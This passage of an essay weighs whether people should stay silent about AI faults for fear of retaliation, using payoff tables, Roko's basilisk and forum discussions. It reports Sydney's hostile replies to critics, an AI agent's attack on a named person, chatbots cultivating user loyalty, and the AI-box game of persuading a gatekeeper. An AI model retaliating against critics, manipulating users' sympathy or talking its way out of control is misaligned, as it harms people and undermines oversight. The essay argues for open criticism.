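| 2% | 0% | −10 | 0 |
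| 2% | 1.5% | −10 | −15 |
| 2% | 3% | −10 | −30 |

(An AI that punished only flatterers would not add to *r*, since Ana could keep quiet without praising anyone. It would matter if her fear led her to write compliments.)

The larger the punishment, the smaller *q* − *r* must be for posting to be the better choice. If Ana would lose 1 billion by being punished, posting is better only when *q* − *r* is below one in 100 million. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that it is easy to argue that infinite rewards from rival gods cancel out, but finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match, and otherwise a tiny difference in probability determines the choice. If *r* were instead larger than *q* by one in a million, then by the same reasoning Ana should criticise AI even if she hated doing it.

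### Is criticism more dangerous than silence?

There is some reason to think that *q* is larger. People take revenge for insults far more often than they punish someone for saying nothing, and a model that learned vengefulness from human writing would presumably learn that pattern too. Sydney's hostile replies, for example, were about people who had exposed or criticised it.

A LessWrong user argued more generally that an AI that prefers to have been built seems much more likely than one with the opposite preference, because being built would help an AI achieve many different goals. The user contrasted this with Pascal's wager, where it is easy to swap the god for one who punishes belief. The user also thought the basilisk's fame made it more likely than its rivals, because more people had thought about it.

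Another user replied that helping one AI to exist makes others less likely, and that an idea's popularity among people who know little about future AI hardly affects which AI they end up with. The general argument also supports Roko's version better than Ana's, because almost any AI would benefit from existing, but few would benefit from her silence about another company's chatbot.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might, for all anyone knows, cause immense suffering because of some AI's "wacky programming". People type it anyway, since it could just as easily prevent suffering. Another commenter answered that a mugger's threat is different, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Ana has no such statement from the AI. With an acausal threat, she has to invent the AI's demands as well as its intentions, so she has little reason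 to think that *q* and *r* differ.

If the motive is spite, *q* is probably larger, but with the original numbers, silence is the better choice only if the gap exceeds one percentage point. An AI would need to be able to hurt Ana, bear a grudge against critics of earlier systems, connect the post with her and think her worth punishing. If she gives each of these a 20% chance, assuming the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.16%. She also needs to count only the *extra* risk from one more post. If she has already published 200 hostile remarks, an AI that would punish her for 201 would almost certainly have punished her for 200.

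If she sets the harm of punishment at 1 billion, these estimates don't justify speaking, because 0.16% is far more than one in 100 million. But if she bases her decisions on chances that small, she has to count all of them, including the chance that silence makes a vengeful AI more likely.

### What silence costs

Ana's payoffs include only what a post is worth to her. Public criticism also helps other people, because developers can't find every fault themselves. Users published Sydney's threats within days of its launch, and Microsoft soon shortened its conversations. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter reassured an anxious user that Sydney's aggressive replies might do some good by drawing attention to the risks. The commenter was far more afraid of a world in which bad behaviour stayed hidden until things got really bad.

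Suppose a post is worth 10 units to Ana and 30 to everyone else, and punishment would do her 1,000 units of harm. If she cares about others' benefit as much as her own, she should publish the post unless it raises her chance of punishment by more than four percentage points. Most rude remarks about chatbots are worth far less. But a remark with too little influence to help people probably couldn't do an AI much harm either, so spite would be the main reason to punish its author.

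Silence could also increase the danger Ana is trying to avoid. A developer that hears no complaints about a vindictive model has less reason to fix it, and that model's successors may be the AIs she fears. Her own silence would make very little difference, but under the fallback argument even very small effects matter, so she can't count the tiny chance of punishment and leave out this effect of her silence.

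In the 2023 thread under Yitz's post about Bing, people who disapproved of self-censorship described it in themselves. Yitz was nervous even about publishing the post. Yitz had once won money as the gatekeeper in a role-play where another person plays an AI and tries to talk the gatekeeper into letting it out of a box. Yitz now suspected that a real AI could get the box opened, or at least get Yitz to talk about it less, and doubted being the only person affected. Another user felt no anxiety but was aware of possible retribution, and found that writing the comment took "a surprising amount of self-will".

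A third commenter thought the risk was too small to make self-censorship rational, but that the chilling effect still deserved attention. They didn't expect many people to censor themselves unless cases of AI retaliation became public. The agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh came close to being such a case, though it didn't silence him. A few voluntary comments aren't enough to establish how common self-censorship is, especially since anyone fully silenced would not have commented.

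### When the worry won't stop

For some people, worrying about such threats is far worse than having to delete a tweet. Raemon (2023) writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month LessWrong's moderators get a new user who is worried about Roko's basilisk or a similar threat. Other users used to explain why the threat fails, and the new user would raise a special case they had not covered. In Raemon's experience, no explanation quite satisfied these people, because they still wondered whether they had misunderstood it.

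Raemon thinks that many people who fear these threats are caught in an anxiety loop, in which studying the threat feeds the fear. They might do better to think about something else interesting or go outside. Raemon also recommends sleep, exercise, seeing friends and talking to a therapist, and suggests asking a psychiatrist about persistent, intrusive thoughts. Raemon guesses that depression or anxiety serious enough to need medical attention is relevant in over 30% of cases that last more than a month. For people whose friends dismiss the problem, there is a script for asking a friend to take it seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of moving on afterwards.

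Raemon also argues that if thinking about acausal threats is dangerous, people should stop, and if it isn't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. This argument works well for acausal threats but doesn't rule out a spiteful AI, though worrying wouldn't protect Ana from that either.

Raemon admits that the advice is a set of first guesses. Raemon had not seen anyone go from being very worried to not being worried, but did know roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously without fearing extortion. One commenter on Raemon's post had been thinking about the subject for around ten months, had spent the last few days reading about it to try to confront the fear, and felt stuck. For this commenter, a passage about the norms that distant intelligences might share, which Raemon had included to reassure readers, had made it "a bit more scary". Another commenter objected that making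 "moving on" the goal is a way of not taking a question seriously, but agreed that moving on is often the right thing.

### Courtesy and appeasement

A person can be polite to a chatbot without fearing it. They may think it might have feelings, or that cruelty is wrong even when the target has none. Appeasement means changing what one says to avoid retaliation. The two can look identical from the outside, but only appeasement would stop if the person learned that no AI could ever hurt them.

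The commenter in Yitz's thread who compared chatbots to babies wanted to be courteous to them but refused to appease them. They doubted that Bing was conscious, but thought that a system that might be or become conscious deserved care. They planned to argue for AI's rights, point out its mistakes with compassion and oppose it when it threatened harm. If an AI hurt them for this, they wrote, "so be it". Another commenter, who already regarded AIs as people, also rejected silence about their faults and recommended discussing them kindly.

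There are reasons to be wary of courtesy too. One person in the thread asked how anyone could judge what a language model feels when it can produce any kind of false statement. Sympathy can discourage criticism as effectively as fear. Some Reddit users were angry with the journalists who had criticised Sydney. A commenter thought many users had become attached to a chatbot that expressed love, asked for protection and called people heroes when they offered it. A company whose product inspires that much loyalty will face less criticism, whether or not the product feels anything.

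Nobody can prove that retaliation will never happen, and someone with nothing important to say about a chatbot loses little by not insulting it. But the demands people imagine a future AI making can keep growing, and Mowshowitz's worry about placating whoever seems likely to gain power applies here too.

If Ana wants to lower her risk of punishment, civil criticism is probably a better choice than silence. It would give an AI that resents insults less to resent, and an AI that punishes people for hiding faults no reason to punish her. Suppose a rude post is worth 10 to her and carries a 2% chance of punishment, a civil post is worth 9 and carries a 0.5% chance, and being punished is worth −1,000. Even if no AI would ever punish silence, the expected value is −10 for the rude post, 0 for silence and 4 for the civil post.
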